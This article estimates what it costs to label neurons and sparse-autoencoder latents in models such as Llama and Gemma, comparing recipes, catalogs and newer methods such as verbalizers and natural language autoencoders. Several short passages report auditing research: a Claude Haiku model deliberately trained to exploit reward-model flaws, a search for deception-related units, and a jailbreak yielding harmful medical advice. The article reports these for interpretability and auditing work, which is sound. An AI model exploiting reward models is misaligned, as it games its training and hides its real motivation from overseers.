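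At $200 to $600 per million, describing all 6.9 million latents would cost between $1,400 and $4,100. Scoring all the descriptions by fuzzing and detection, with 100 excerpts per latent, would cost about $87,000. Paulo and colleagues instead scored samples, using a little over 500 latents for most comparisons. Scoring 500 latents with 200 excerpts each costs about $13. A sample gives a good estimate of the average quality of a label set, but someone who looks up a particular latent won't know whether its description is good.

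An automated account requested Neuronpedia's own labels for Gemma Scope in bulk, and GPT-4o mini wrote them using Neuronpedia's version of OpenAI's token-activation prompt. In tests by Boggust and colleagues, this prompt cost more than EleutherAI's format and was less accurate. At the token counts from those tests, labeling all 33.9 million latents this way would cost about $7,200. It isn't clear how many of the latents have such a label.

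In November 2025, the site refreshed many of the labels with a new prompt that it had designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* lists the layers and widths, all for the residual stream. The totals here are calculated from the exact widths:

| Model | Layers | Widths | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
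| Gemma 2 2B | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 | 16K and 65K | 409,600 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 | 16K and 131K | 737,280 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 9, 20, 31 | 16K and 131K | 442,368 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22, 34 | 131K | 393,216 |
| Total | | | 1,982,464 |

If the refresh covered every latent in these dictionaries, it reached about 6% of the main release. At GPT-4o mini's prices, two million descriptions would cost around $400, though a reasoning model may use many more output tokens. Latents in other layers can still have only the old label. For example, the only label on Neuronpedia for one latent at layer 10 of the 2B model is GPT-4o mini's "references to access and availability of resources or information".

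The new labels tend to be shorter. For one latent in the 9B chat model, Neuronpedia has the old label "references to datasets and their characteristics" and the new label "dataset". For a latent in the 2B model, the old label describes phrases related to accessing resources or services. One newer model wrote "access to resources", and another wrote that the latent fires on "to" followed by resources. The last label may be the most useful, if it is right, because it names the token the latent fires on.

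Sometimes the labels disagree completely. GPT-4o mini described latent 44,472 at layer 9 of the 9B chat model as words related to explanations or definitions. The newer Gemini label is just a square root sign. A user then asked GPT-5 mini, which described the latent as firing on the first word after an unusual spacing character. All three labels are on Neuronpedia. Adding a second cheap label can reveal such doubtful cases, but a reader still has to check the excerpts or score the labels to tell which to trust.

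### How much of Gemma Scope 2 has labels?

The labels for Gemma Scope 2 are probably still incomplete, and there is no public count of them. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (January 2026) that people could browse more than 64 million SAE and transcoder latents on Neuronpedia, across ten Gemma 3 models. That is about 14% of the release's roughly 471 million single-layer latents, counting each dictionary at one level of sparsity. The share with labels was lower, because a latent can have a page with excerpts but no description.

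Chanin and colleagues expected to finish the remaining pages and labels by February 14 and promised an update in the next newsletter. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) was that next newsletter, but it came out in April and didn't mention the labels. No later headline in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, through November 2026, announces that the labels are complete.

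Individual entries on Neuronpedia show that coverage was uneven in the spring. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled latent 152 at layer 12 of the 12B chat model "describing concepts or examples", which is so vague that it could fit a large share of all text. The label has no score. Latent 2,662 at layer 24 of the same model had no description in April, and a transcoder latent in the 4B chat model had none in May.

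The gap at layer 24 is a little surprising because it is in one of the dictionaries people are most likely to use. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream dictionaries with 262K latents and medium sparsity, at four selected layers of each model, for most purposes, and layer 24 is one of those four in the 12B model. The latent may never have fired on the text Neuronpedia used, although that text contained 122 million tokens (238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each). For the first Gemma Scope, many of the site's pages used only about 3 million.

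Describing all 64 million latents would cost about $13,000 at $200 per million. Scoring them by fuzzing and detection would cost around $800,000 at the 2024 prices for Llama 70B. Cheaper models and reused prompts would lower both figures, but a small organization could more easily afford a complete set of labels than a complete set of scores.

Neuronpedia is looking for cheaper methods. Lin and Chanin write in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that labels from frontier models can be expensive and that scoring costs even more. They experimented with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models, one of which translates activations into text and the other translates the text back. When they gave the first model a latent's direction instead of an ordinary activation, it sometimes wrote a reasonable description. This method needs no excerpts, and the model that writes the description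 is cheaper to run than a frontier model.

Lin and Chanin also tried to score existing labels with the pair. Turning a label back into activations and comparing the result with the latent's direction almost always produced a very low score. They got better results by having the first model describe the latent and measuring how similar that description was to the existing label. They stress that the experiments were informal and that they don't know why the method sometimes works. These autoencoders can also hallucinate, and each one covers a single layer of a single model, so a lab would have to train many to label a suite like Gemma Scope 2.

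## Which catalog costs more when both are priced the same way?

For Llama-3.1-8B, describing every latent in Llama Scope would cost about 23 times as much as describing every neuron with the same method. But the method affects the cost more than whether it is applied to neurons or latents. Transluce's method costs about 144 times as much per description as a single unscored attempt. A lab could therefore describe all 21 million Llama Scope latents, with one unscored attempt each, for about a sixth of what Transluce spent on the neurons.

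### Three recipes and three catalogs

In the cheap recipe, which EleutherAI priced in July 2024, GPT-4o mini writes one description per unit and nobody tests it. This costs $160 per million descriptions. The middle recipe adds a fuzzing score from Llama 70B on 100 excerpts per unit, which brings the total to $6,920 per million at the price Paulo and colleagues give for fuzzing. The careful recipe, from Transluce, generates 25 candidates for each description and scores each candidate by simulation. It costs $23,025 per million.

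Multiplying these prices by the size of each catalog gives the table below. Only the cost of the careful neuron catalog was actually paid, and the other costs are calculated.

| Catalog | Descriptions | Cheap | With fuzzing | Careful | Dictionary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B neurons | 917,504 | $147 | $6,300 | $21,000 | $0 |
| Llama Scope latents | 20,971,520 | $3,400 | $145,000 | $483,000 | $15,000 to $73,000 |
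| Gemma Scope latents | 33,931,264 | $5,400 | $235,000 | $781,000 | $110,000 to $550,000 |

These counts include each dictionary once, at one level of sparsity. Describing the roughly 150 million latents in the full Gemma Scope release would cost about $24,000 with the cheap recipe and almost $3.5 million with the careful one. For the 236 million latents in Gemma Scope 2, not counting the chat versions, the same recipes would cost $38,000 and $5.4 million.

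The table assumes that a neuron and a latent cost the same to describe. This is reasonable for writing the descriptions, since the explainer reads a similar prompt in both cases. Choi and colleagues say their method also works for SAE features. Retraining the simulator for latents should cost only a few hundred dollars, compared with $483,000.

The latent bills are slightly too high because they include latents that never fire. If 15% of the latents in every 131K dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never fired, as Paulo and colleagues found for the residual stream on their web text, Gemma Scope would need about 2.5 million fewer descriptions, and its bill would fall by 7% under any of the recipes.

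### Why the recipe matters more than the count

Most of the 144-fold difference between the cheap and careful recipes comes from writing 25 candidates instead of one. The fine-tuned explainer doubled the price per token, and the longer prompts made each attempt about 2.17 times as expensive again. Simulation then added 32% to the total:

$$25 \times 2 \times 2.17 \times 1.324 \approx 144$$

A lab can change any of these factors without changing what it describes. With five candidates per neuron instead of 25, for example, the whole Llama catalog would cost about $4,200. But the factor of 23 between neurons and latents depends only on how many dictionaries the lab includes.

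Some methods cost even more than the careful recipe. Scoring a single description on 100 excerpts with a prompted Llama 70B simulator costs more than Transluce paid to write and score all 25 candidates. Token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $46 million for Llama Scope. No lab would do this, but the estimate shows that the number of latents is a poor guide to a catalog's price.

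Published projects use different methods and models, so comparing their costs doesn't isolate the difference between neurons and latents. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, while Transluce spent $21,125 on fewer than half a million neurons. By these figures, each neuron cost 53 times as much as each latent. Describing both polarities of each neuron accounts for a factor of two, and the description method and model prices account for the remaining factor of about 27.

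Labeling every latent in Gemma Scope costs $5,400 with the cheap recipe. Someone who instead multiplies Transluce's price by the number of latents gets $781,000 and may make the opposite mistake, concluding that only a large company could label them.

### Who pays for the dictionaries

The table lists dictionary training separately because a lab that downloads existing dictionaries doesn't pay for it.

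The training estimate for Llama Scope assumes that all 256 dictionaries train on 8 billion tokens each and share one pass through the language model. At the chip speeds and prices used earlier for Gemma Scope, this costs between $15,000 and $73,000. Llama Scope generated activations during training instead of storing them for every dictionary, so repeating its method on the same amount of text would cost more.

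Choi and colleagues listed the lack of training overhead as one advantage of neurons. They published their catalog on October 23, 2024, four days before the date on the Llama Scope paper. Anyone who wants to describe this model's latents today can use the Llama Scope dictionaries and avoid the cost of training new ones. Neurons still have the advantage in any new model for which nobody has released dictionaries.

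Whether training or labeling costs more depends on the labeling recipe. Training Gemma Scope costs 20 to 100 times as much as labeling it with the cheap recipe, but less than labeling it with the careful one, even at the highest training price in the table. A lab that trains its own dictionaries and makes one attempt at each description should therefore look for savings in training, while one that follows Transluce's recipe should first look at how many latents it describes and how many candidate descriptions it writes for each.

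### If a lab labels one dictionary per layer

Most of the 23-fold difference disappears if the lab labels only one narrow dictionary per layer. For Gemma 2 2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists 239,616 MLP neurons and 425,984 latents, with one 16K residual-stream dictionary for each of the 26 layers. Gemma 2's neurons are gated like Llama's and can have positive or negative activations, so describing both polarities takes 479,232 descriptions.

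The costs in this table use the same three recipes and leave out training:

| Catalog | Descriptions | Cheap | With fuzzing | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B neurons, both polarities | 917,504 | $147 | $6,300 | $21,100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one 32K dictionary per layer | 1,048,576 | $168 | $7,300 | $24,100 |
| Gemma 2 2B neurons, both polarities | 479,232 | $77 | $3,300 | $11,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, one 16K dictionary per layer | 425,984 | $68 | $2,900 | $9,800 |

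The latents cost 14% more to label than the neurons for Llama and 11% less for Gemma 2 2B. If the lab labeled every dictionary in the main release for Gemma 2 2B, the latents would cost 22 times as much as the neurons, so which catalog costs more depends on how many of the dictionaries the lab labels.

The ranking also depends on whether a complete catalog needs one description per neuron or one for each polarity. With one per neuron, describing the Gemma neurons under the careful recipe would cost $5,500, again less than describing the latents.

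Training costs can also change which catalog costs more. Training the 26 narrow Gemma dictionaries on 4 billion tokens would take about 150 A100-hours, or $270, if they shared one pass through the model. Adding this makes the latents several times as expensive as the neurons under the cheap recipe, but they remain slightly cheaper under the careful recipe, at about $10,100.

A researcher may want a wider dictionary, however. The guide to one set of newer dictionaries, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends widths of 64K or 256K. For work that doesn't trace whole circuits, it also recommends the dictionaries that cover only a subset of layers, which for this model is four. Four 256K residual-stream dictionaries have 1,048,576 latents, the same number as one 32K dictionary for each of Llama's 32 layers. Describing them would cost the same $168 to $24,100, but the lab would get detailed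 coverage of four layers instead of coarser coverage of the whole model.

### The same work at late-2026 prices

GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, September 22, 2026). The next table applies these prices to the 2024 token counts, with the simulator in the careful recipe still priced at Transluce's old rate for rented GPUs.

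| Recipe | Per million, 2024 | Per million, late 2026 | Llama neurons | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $160 | $111 | $102 | $2,300 | $3,800 |
| With fuzzing | $6,920 | $2,200 | $2,000 | $46,000 | $75,000 |
| Careful | $23,025 | $11,500 | $10,600 | $241,000 | $390,000 |

The careful neuron catalog now costs half as much, and simulation makes up almost half of the new cost. The careful recipe costs about 103 times as much as the cheap one, down from 144 times. The cost ratio between neurons and latents stays at 23 because the price cut applies equally to both.

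Caching could make fuzzing even cheaper. An enterprise rate card from OpenAI lists repeated input to GPT-6 Luna at a tenth of the normal price. If the instructions in every fuzzing prompt qualified for this discount, a million fuzzing scores would cost about $800 instead of $2,100. They might not qualify, since each prompt has only about 1,000 tokens and providers often cache only longer ones. A lab could put more excerpts in each prompt, but it would need to check that this didn't change the scores.

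Small-model prices can change quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% at the end of July, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. Processing Transluce's explainer tokens with that model would have cost about $54,000 before the cut and $10,900 after it. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Luna reduced the cost to $5,400.

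But not every older model was expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page still listed GPT-4o mini at its 2024 price, which is only 50% above GPT-6 Luna's for input. The cheap recipe cost so little in 2024 that using a newer model saves little money.

The same page lists half-price batch processing for many models, which suits a job that doesn't need to finish within minutes. For a customer that already has a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, the batch price would cut Transluce's explainer bill from $15,951 to $7,976 with no change to the recipe. At the batch price of GPT-5 nano, $0.025 for input and $0.20 for output, the cheap recipe would cost about $30 per million descriptions. A lab could then label all 33.9 million Gemma Scope latents for about $1,000.

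Those figures assume that the model writes only the description. Newer small models, including GPT-5.6 Luna according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page, can also produce reasoning tokens before the answer, and these count as output. An extra 200 tokens per attempt would add $100 per million descriptions at GPT-6 Luna's prices, nearly doubling the cost of the cheap recipe. It would add about $2,300 to the careful neuron catalog. A lab should probably keep reasoning to a minimum, since neither Transluce nor EleutherAI got a clear benefit from asking the explainer to reason.

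The new prices are for GPT-6 Luna, which isn't fine-tuned for the task, so the careful recipe would also work less well. If GPT-6 Luna needed three times as many samples as a fine-tuned model, as the ordinary GPT-4o mini did, writing and scoring the neuron catalog would cost about $32,000, more than Transluce paid in 2024. A newer model may well need fewer samples than that without fine-tuning, but a lab should test GPT-6 Luna on a few thousand neurons before budgeting for the lower price.

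### Are latents better value?

Price per description may be the wrong measure if latents are clearer than neurons. A vague description costs as much as a precise one but may not help anyone searching the catalog.

EleutherAI's results support this objection. In Llama 3.1 8B, MLP latents outscored neurons 0.79 to 0.55 on fuzzing and by a similar margin on detection. The gap was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, where neurons scored 0.62 on fuzzing and latents from a 16K dictionary scored 0.73.

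He and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 768 latents from dictionaries at three layers, checked some of them by hand, and found that about 10% weren't interpretable. Suppose the other 90% get usable descriptions, but only half of the neuron descriptions are usable, which is an invented figure. At the careful recipe's price, a usable description would then cost 2.6 cents for a latent and 4.6 cents for a neuron. The lab would get about 940,000 usable descriptions for $24,100 from one 32K dictionary per layer, compared with 460,000 for $21,100 from the neurons. The latents would be better value as long as their usable share was more than slightly higher than the neurons'.

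Labeling all of Llama Scope would still cost the lab $483,000, and many of the 19 million usable descriptions it would get would be for overlapping latents. Better value per description is a good reason to label some dictionaries, but a much weaker reason to label all of them.

Using the same recipe for both is also a problem because latents are clearer than neurons. If one attempt is enough for a latent but a neuron needs 25, a lab that wants equally good descriptions should compare $21,000 for the neurons with $3,400 for Llama Scope. Llama Scope would then be cheaper, despite being the larger catalog. Adding fuzzing scores to the latents would raise their cost to $145,000 and make them the more expensive catalog again.

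The evidence that neurons need 25 attempts is mixed. Single attempts did almost as well as Transluce's descriptions in the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, but they did poorly in EleutherAI's fuzzing test, which uses excerpts from the whole range of a unit's activations. A description from a single attempt may be good enough to find text that activates the neuron strongly but a poor guide to its weaker activity.

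Dividing each project's score by its price can't show which catalog costs more, because the scores come from different describers and metrics. A simulation score is a correlation with chance at 0, while a fuzzing score is an accuracy with chance at 0.5. Both also change with the explainer, the scorer and the choice of excerpts.

High scores may also overstate the value of the descriptions a lab pays for. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for trained models and models with random weights. A latent can therefore have a clear, accurate description without representing anything useful that the model learned. Scores are low when the dictionary itself is untrained. In EleutherAI's tests, latents from an SAE with random weights had a median fuzzing score of only 0.55. Llama's neurons had the same score, even though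 they are certainly part of how the model works. The fuzzing score measures how well a description predicts a unit's activity, so a unit that is hard to describe can score low and still be important to the model.

Comparing quality with cost is safer within one pipeline and one metric. Paulo and colleagues found that showing the explainer 40 excerpts instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, while 60 excerpts gave 0.75. At their price for Llama 70B, the extra 30 excerpts cost about $330 per million latents. Moving from a 16K to a 131K dictionary also raised the median from 0.73 to 0.76, but it gives the lab eight times as many latents to describe. With one dictionary at each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, the total rises from about 690,000 descriptions to 5.5 million. With fuzzing scores included, the 2024 bill would rise from $4,800 to $38,000. A 0.03 gain in the median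 score is a poor reason to pay for the wider dictionaries, though a lab might still want them for their more specific latents.

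## Does every unit need a description?

To explain one behavior, a researcher can often trace it to a few hundred units and describe only those, for less than $10 even with the careful recipe. Searching a model by meaning requires a description of every unit, because an unlabeled unit can't appear in the results. For latents, newer methods may make the choice between describing some units and describing all of them less important, since they can label a whole dictionary for a few dollars. Another method describes a whole activation instead of individual units.

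### The case for labeling everything

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has neurons related to deceiving its users, but has no suspicious answer to start from. The auditor can search a full catalog of descriptions for "deception". Even one such search requires a description of every neuron, so labeling a few at a time doesn't help.

The auditor could instead write text about deception, run it through the model and label whichever units respond. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of search depends on people's guesses about which concepts to look for and how to define them. A unit that represents something nobody thought of would stay unlabeled.

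A full set of labels may contain few useful ones. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random latents from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 262,144 latents, at layer 31 of the 27B chat model. For 155, the top excerpts had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. The team's automatic filter was about as strict, leaving too few latents for a training set of 24,000. This implies that at most a tenth of the dictionary passed.

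GPT-4o rated only about 10% of Llama Scope's latents uninterpretable, a much smaller share than human raters found in the Gemma dictionary. The Gemma dictionary is wider, and human raters may be stricter than GPT-4o. The Gemma result also comes from only one dictionary, but if it is typical, a lab that labels everything pays to label almost nine entries for each good one.

Labels also can't describe a concept that the dictionary lacks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. The agent's SAE had latents for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Access to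 the SAE didn't reliably help the agent find the cause.

### Tracing one behavior to 200 neurons

The best evidence for labeling on demand comes from the subject-verb agreement tests by Arora and colleagues. They used four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to harder ones like "The secretaries near the cars", where a second noun comes between the subject and the verb. They paired each sentence with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural. For each task, they used 300 pairs to find the important neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

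The score *m* is the model's preference for the right verb form, measured as the difference between its scores for the two forms. To estimate how much neuron *v* matters, the team multiplied the change in its activation between the twins by the sensitivity of *m* to that activation:

$$\text{Attr}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

This method, RelP, calculates the sensitivity on a simplified version of the model, in which the nonlinear steps act as fixed multipliers with values taken from the current sentence. One backward pass (the calculation used in training to find how each number affects the result) gives the sensitivity for every neuron. Integrated gradients, the older method, took ten backward passes in the team's setup and usually gave worse results.

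To test a circuit, meaning a chosen set of neurons, the team held every other neuron at its average activation and measured how much of the preference survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit is enough by itself. The team also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others unchanged. If the preference then disappears, the circuit includes most of the neurons that matter.

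About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The comparison used Llama Scope's 32K dictionaries. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than the latent circuits, but RelP eliminated this difference. Circuits made from the MLP's output instead of its hidden neurons were about 100 times larger, which may explain why earlier researchers thought neurons were a poor choice. Tests on Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope dictionaries supported these conclusions.

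Two hundred neurons are 0.04% of the model's total. The number of different neurons may be lower, because the count includes a neuron twice if it matters at two tokens. But each of the four tasks has its own circuit, and a broad tendency such as flattery could involve many more neurons.

Tracing also requires someone to first notice a behavior and collect examples of it, so it can't replace the auditor's open-ended search. The examples don't have to be paired sentences, since the neuron circuits stayed small when the team used only the original sentences.

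### What it costs to describe only those neurons

At the A100 speed and price used earlier, tracing 300 pairs of short sentences should cost less than a cent. Tracing also shows whether each neuron's activation is positive or negative, so the lab needs only one description per neuron. Writing 200 descriptions costs $4.60 with the careful recipe and about 3 cents with the cheap one.

Collecting exemplars costs more at first. Transluce's pass over its text to find them cost about $229, and would cost about the same for 200 neurons as for all of them. The first question would therefore cost about $234, and each later one about $5.

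Arora and colleagues used Transluce's existing catalog, so they didn't need to buy descriptions. They asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the answer to 257 neurons. After reading the descriptions, they picked out 23 neurons in six groups, including a group for Texas and a group for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. The catalog describes one neuron as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals. Across 50 such questions, changing that neuron alone switched most answers from the capital to the state. Buying only the 257 descriptions would have cost $5.92.

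A lab can avoid the exemplar pass by describing what neurons do on the traced prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, built a pipeline that records how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. The pipeline groups neurons with similar records and describes each group's inputs and outputs, using Transluce's small explainer and simulator for the inputs.

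A behavior with 16 to 64 groups needs 32 to 128 descriptions. On eight groups from the capitals task, automated descriptions of inputs scored about the same as human ones (0.77 versus 0.78), and automated descriptions of outputs scored higher (0.81 versus 0.65). The pipeline also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that makes Llama give harmful medical advice. But these descriptions apply only to the prompts the lab traced, so they probably can't serve as entries in a general catalog.

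### When does the full catalog become cheaper?

Suppose every question involves 200 neurons that no earlier question involved, and the lab pays the same price *p* for each description either way. The full catalog then costs the same as labeling on demand after *Q* questions:

$$Q = \frac{917{,}504 \times p}{200 \times p} \approx 4{,}600$$

The break-even point is the same for every recipe because the price cancels out. With the careful recipe, 4,600 questions cost about $21,000, the same as Transluce's whole catalog. Exemplars cost the same in both cases.

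Real questions would involve many of the same neurons, and a sensible lab would save its descriptions for reuse. If each question involved 200 neurons chosen at random, 4,600 questions would require only about 63% of the catalog, which would cost $13,400. A lab that saves its descriptions would never spend more than the price of the full catalog, unless descriptions are cheaper in bulk.

The full catalog can still save money by saving researchers' time. If setting up each labeling job takes a researcher 15 minutes at $60 an hour, every question costs another $15. The break-even point then falls to about 1,100 questions, even with saved descriptions. A research team may never ask that many, but a public website might receive them within weeks.

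The case for labeling on demand is stronger for latents. Describing all of Llama Scope with the careful recipe costs $483,000. If each question requires labeling 200 latents, labeling on demand costs less up to about 105,000 questions. It doesn't reduce the cost of training, though, because the lab still needs finished dictionaries before it can trace anything through them.

### Having a model put a latent into words

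Both approaches so far use exemplars to describe each unit. Meng and colleagues' method, SAEVerbalizer, uses only the latent's direction. They add it to the activations of a Gemma 3 model, at the layer where the SAE was trained, while the model reads a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:". The model then completes the sentence. At each of the prompt's last four tokens, the activation *h* becomes

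$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

where *v̂* is the latent's direction scaled to length 1, *n̄* is the average length of the activations there, and α is 0.2.

An ordinary Gemma model can hardly do this, as its answers agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for only 1% to 3% of latents. The team fine-tuned the layers after the insertion point on up to 48,000 latents with good labels. The best version, based on the 27B model, agreed with the existing label for 52% of 1,000 unseen latents that met the same quality standard. It reached 81% on a stricter set of 200 low-numbered latents, which the dictionary's training prioritizes. Training on only 1,500 examples still gave 36% and 74% on these two sets. Smaller models did much worse, and the 1B version stayed at or below 36% on every test set.

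Agreement with Neuronpedia's labels is a rough measure of quality. The judge accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the original, which raised the scores. But some disagreements may come from mistakes in Neuronpedia's labels, and sometimes the new label is more precise. For one latent that fires on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer's is "forever". The test sets also left out latents without a clear label, so it isn't known how the method handles these latents, which are the majority.

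Meng and colleagues don't report computing costs, but the setup probably costs around $180. Labeling a 262K dictionary to get training examples costs $42 with the cheap recipe, and filtering the labels should add a few dollars. Fine-tuning takes 12,000 steps, which would cost about $130 if each took two seconds on eight H100s. After that, describing each latent takes about 65 tokens of processing. Even at a fifth of the H100 speed assumed earlier, this would cost $31 per million latents, or $8 for the whole dictionary.

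A question about 200 latents would then cost less than a cent. But a full catalog made with the cheap recipe costs $42, and training the verbalizer requires those same labels, so the catalog is cheaper from the first question. The verbalizer would have to describe about 1.1 million latents before it saved money. It can describe another dictionary at the same layer without retraining, and agreement on a 65K dictionary was 57% to 66%. For a different model, it needs a small adapter, which should cost a few dollars to train. The adapter slightly improved results for the 1B model's latents but made them worse for the 4B model's.

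The careful recipe, at $6,000 for the same dictionary, would never become cheaper than the verbalizer. But a verbalizer trained on cheap labels is unlikely to produce labels as good as the careful recipe's. Its main advantage is speed on new dictionaries, and once a lab has a verbalizer, it might as well label every latent.

### Reading a latent's weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret latents without using a language model to write descriptions. They compare a latent's decoder direction with the model's output vocabulary to find the tokens it makes more likely, and its encoder direction with the input vocabulary to find the tokens that may activate it. One latent in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and this list is clear enough without a written description.

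There is no upfront cost. For Gemma 2 9B, both comparisons take about 30 seconds on an A100, or 1.5 cents, per million latents, so a full catalog of explainer-written descriptions never becomes cheaper than running them.

Liu and Deng's method needs no activation data for its comparisons, but they used some to check the results. They removed up to 100 latents per layer, one at a time, testing each on the Neuronpedia text that activates it most. Removing a latent changed the model's score for that latent's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for other latents of similar size. A lab that trusts this check doesn't have to repeat it.

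The larger problem is that most latents don't have a clear list of tokens. Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and stood out from the rest of the vocabulary. On the output test, 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B met this standard. The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, and changing them moved Gemma's rates between about 10% and 50%.

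In Llama, only 9% of latents passed the input test, mostly in early layers, while the output test worked best in late layers. A lab that uses only the output test would therefore miss clear latents in the early layers.

Some of the latents that fail may have functions that a list of tokens can't express. Liu and Deng found many whose removal changed the next layer's attention pattern far more than removing an ordinary latent did. A description based on exemplars might also miss this effect. A reasonable compromise would be to accept the token lists that pass and have an explainer describe the rest, although this would cut the number of descriptions it writes by only about a quarter.

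### Describing activations instead of units

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Neuronpedia tried out on latents, have no list of units to label. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, the method replaces the learned dictionary with "ordinary English". The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs, the reconstructor turns them back into an activation, and training minimizes the difference:

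$$\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(\text{verbalizer}(h))\rVert^2$$

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the layer where the lab reads activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

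The NLA lets auditors make some of the open-ended discoveries that a full catalog is meant to allow. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Without having to guess in advance which units were involved, the team saw that the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led them to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

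According to Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents auditing Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The success rate with an NLA is still low, but the SAE's latents hadn't reliably helped.

The descriptions can be wrong. When the model read a rhyme about a rabbit, the NLA's description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details weren't, and that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several neighboring tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by briefly rewarding true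 ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that costs $1,440, not counting the Claude summaries. The choice of layer matters, since the explanations from an NLA for a later layer of the Haiku model never mentioned reward models. Training an NLA for each of Gemma's 62 layers would cost about $89,000.

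After training, each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. If Gemma's output costs as much as GPT-6 Luna's, a question that requires reading 200 activations costs 5 cents. The table compares this with labeling the 262K dictionary at the same layer, which a lab can download. It shows how many questions it takes before the full set of labels becomes cheaper:

| Labels for the dictionary | Cost of labels | If the lab trains the NLA | If the lab downloads the NLA |
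|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $42 | 0 | 840 |
| With fuzzing | $1,800 | 7,500 | 36,000 |
| Careful | $6,000 | 92,000 | 121,000 |

The last column already applies to a few models. In *NLA Models*, kitft has released NLAs for one layer each of several open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Outsiders can also train their own. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes one for Qwen2.5-7B that explained 70% of the variation after training on 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in the original setup.

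Describing a long transcript costs much more than describing the 200 activations in the table. Reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces 5 million tokens of description, which costs $2.50 at the same price per token. For a frontier model that costs 50 times as much per token, the total would be $125. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a much longer transcript.

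Bazzani and Mossing cut the number of readings by averaging the activations of neighboring tokens. With windows of 16 tokens, the 200-token question would need 13 readings and cost about a third of a cent. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, averaging over moderately wide windows made the model's invented facts easier to detect, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage. But the same averaging made a secret word harder to recover, because that signal was concentrated at the start of the answer.

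An NLA also can't replace a catalog for someone who wants to know which parts of the model to change, because its text doesn't identify any neurons or latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did use one for steering, however. They edited a description to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with "mouse", turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then wrote the new rhyme about half the time, sometimes in garbled sentences.

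## How does cost shape what nonprofit labs release openly?

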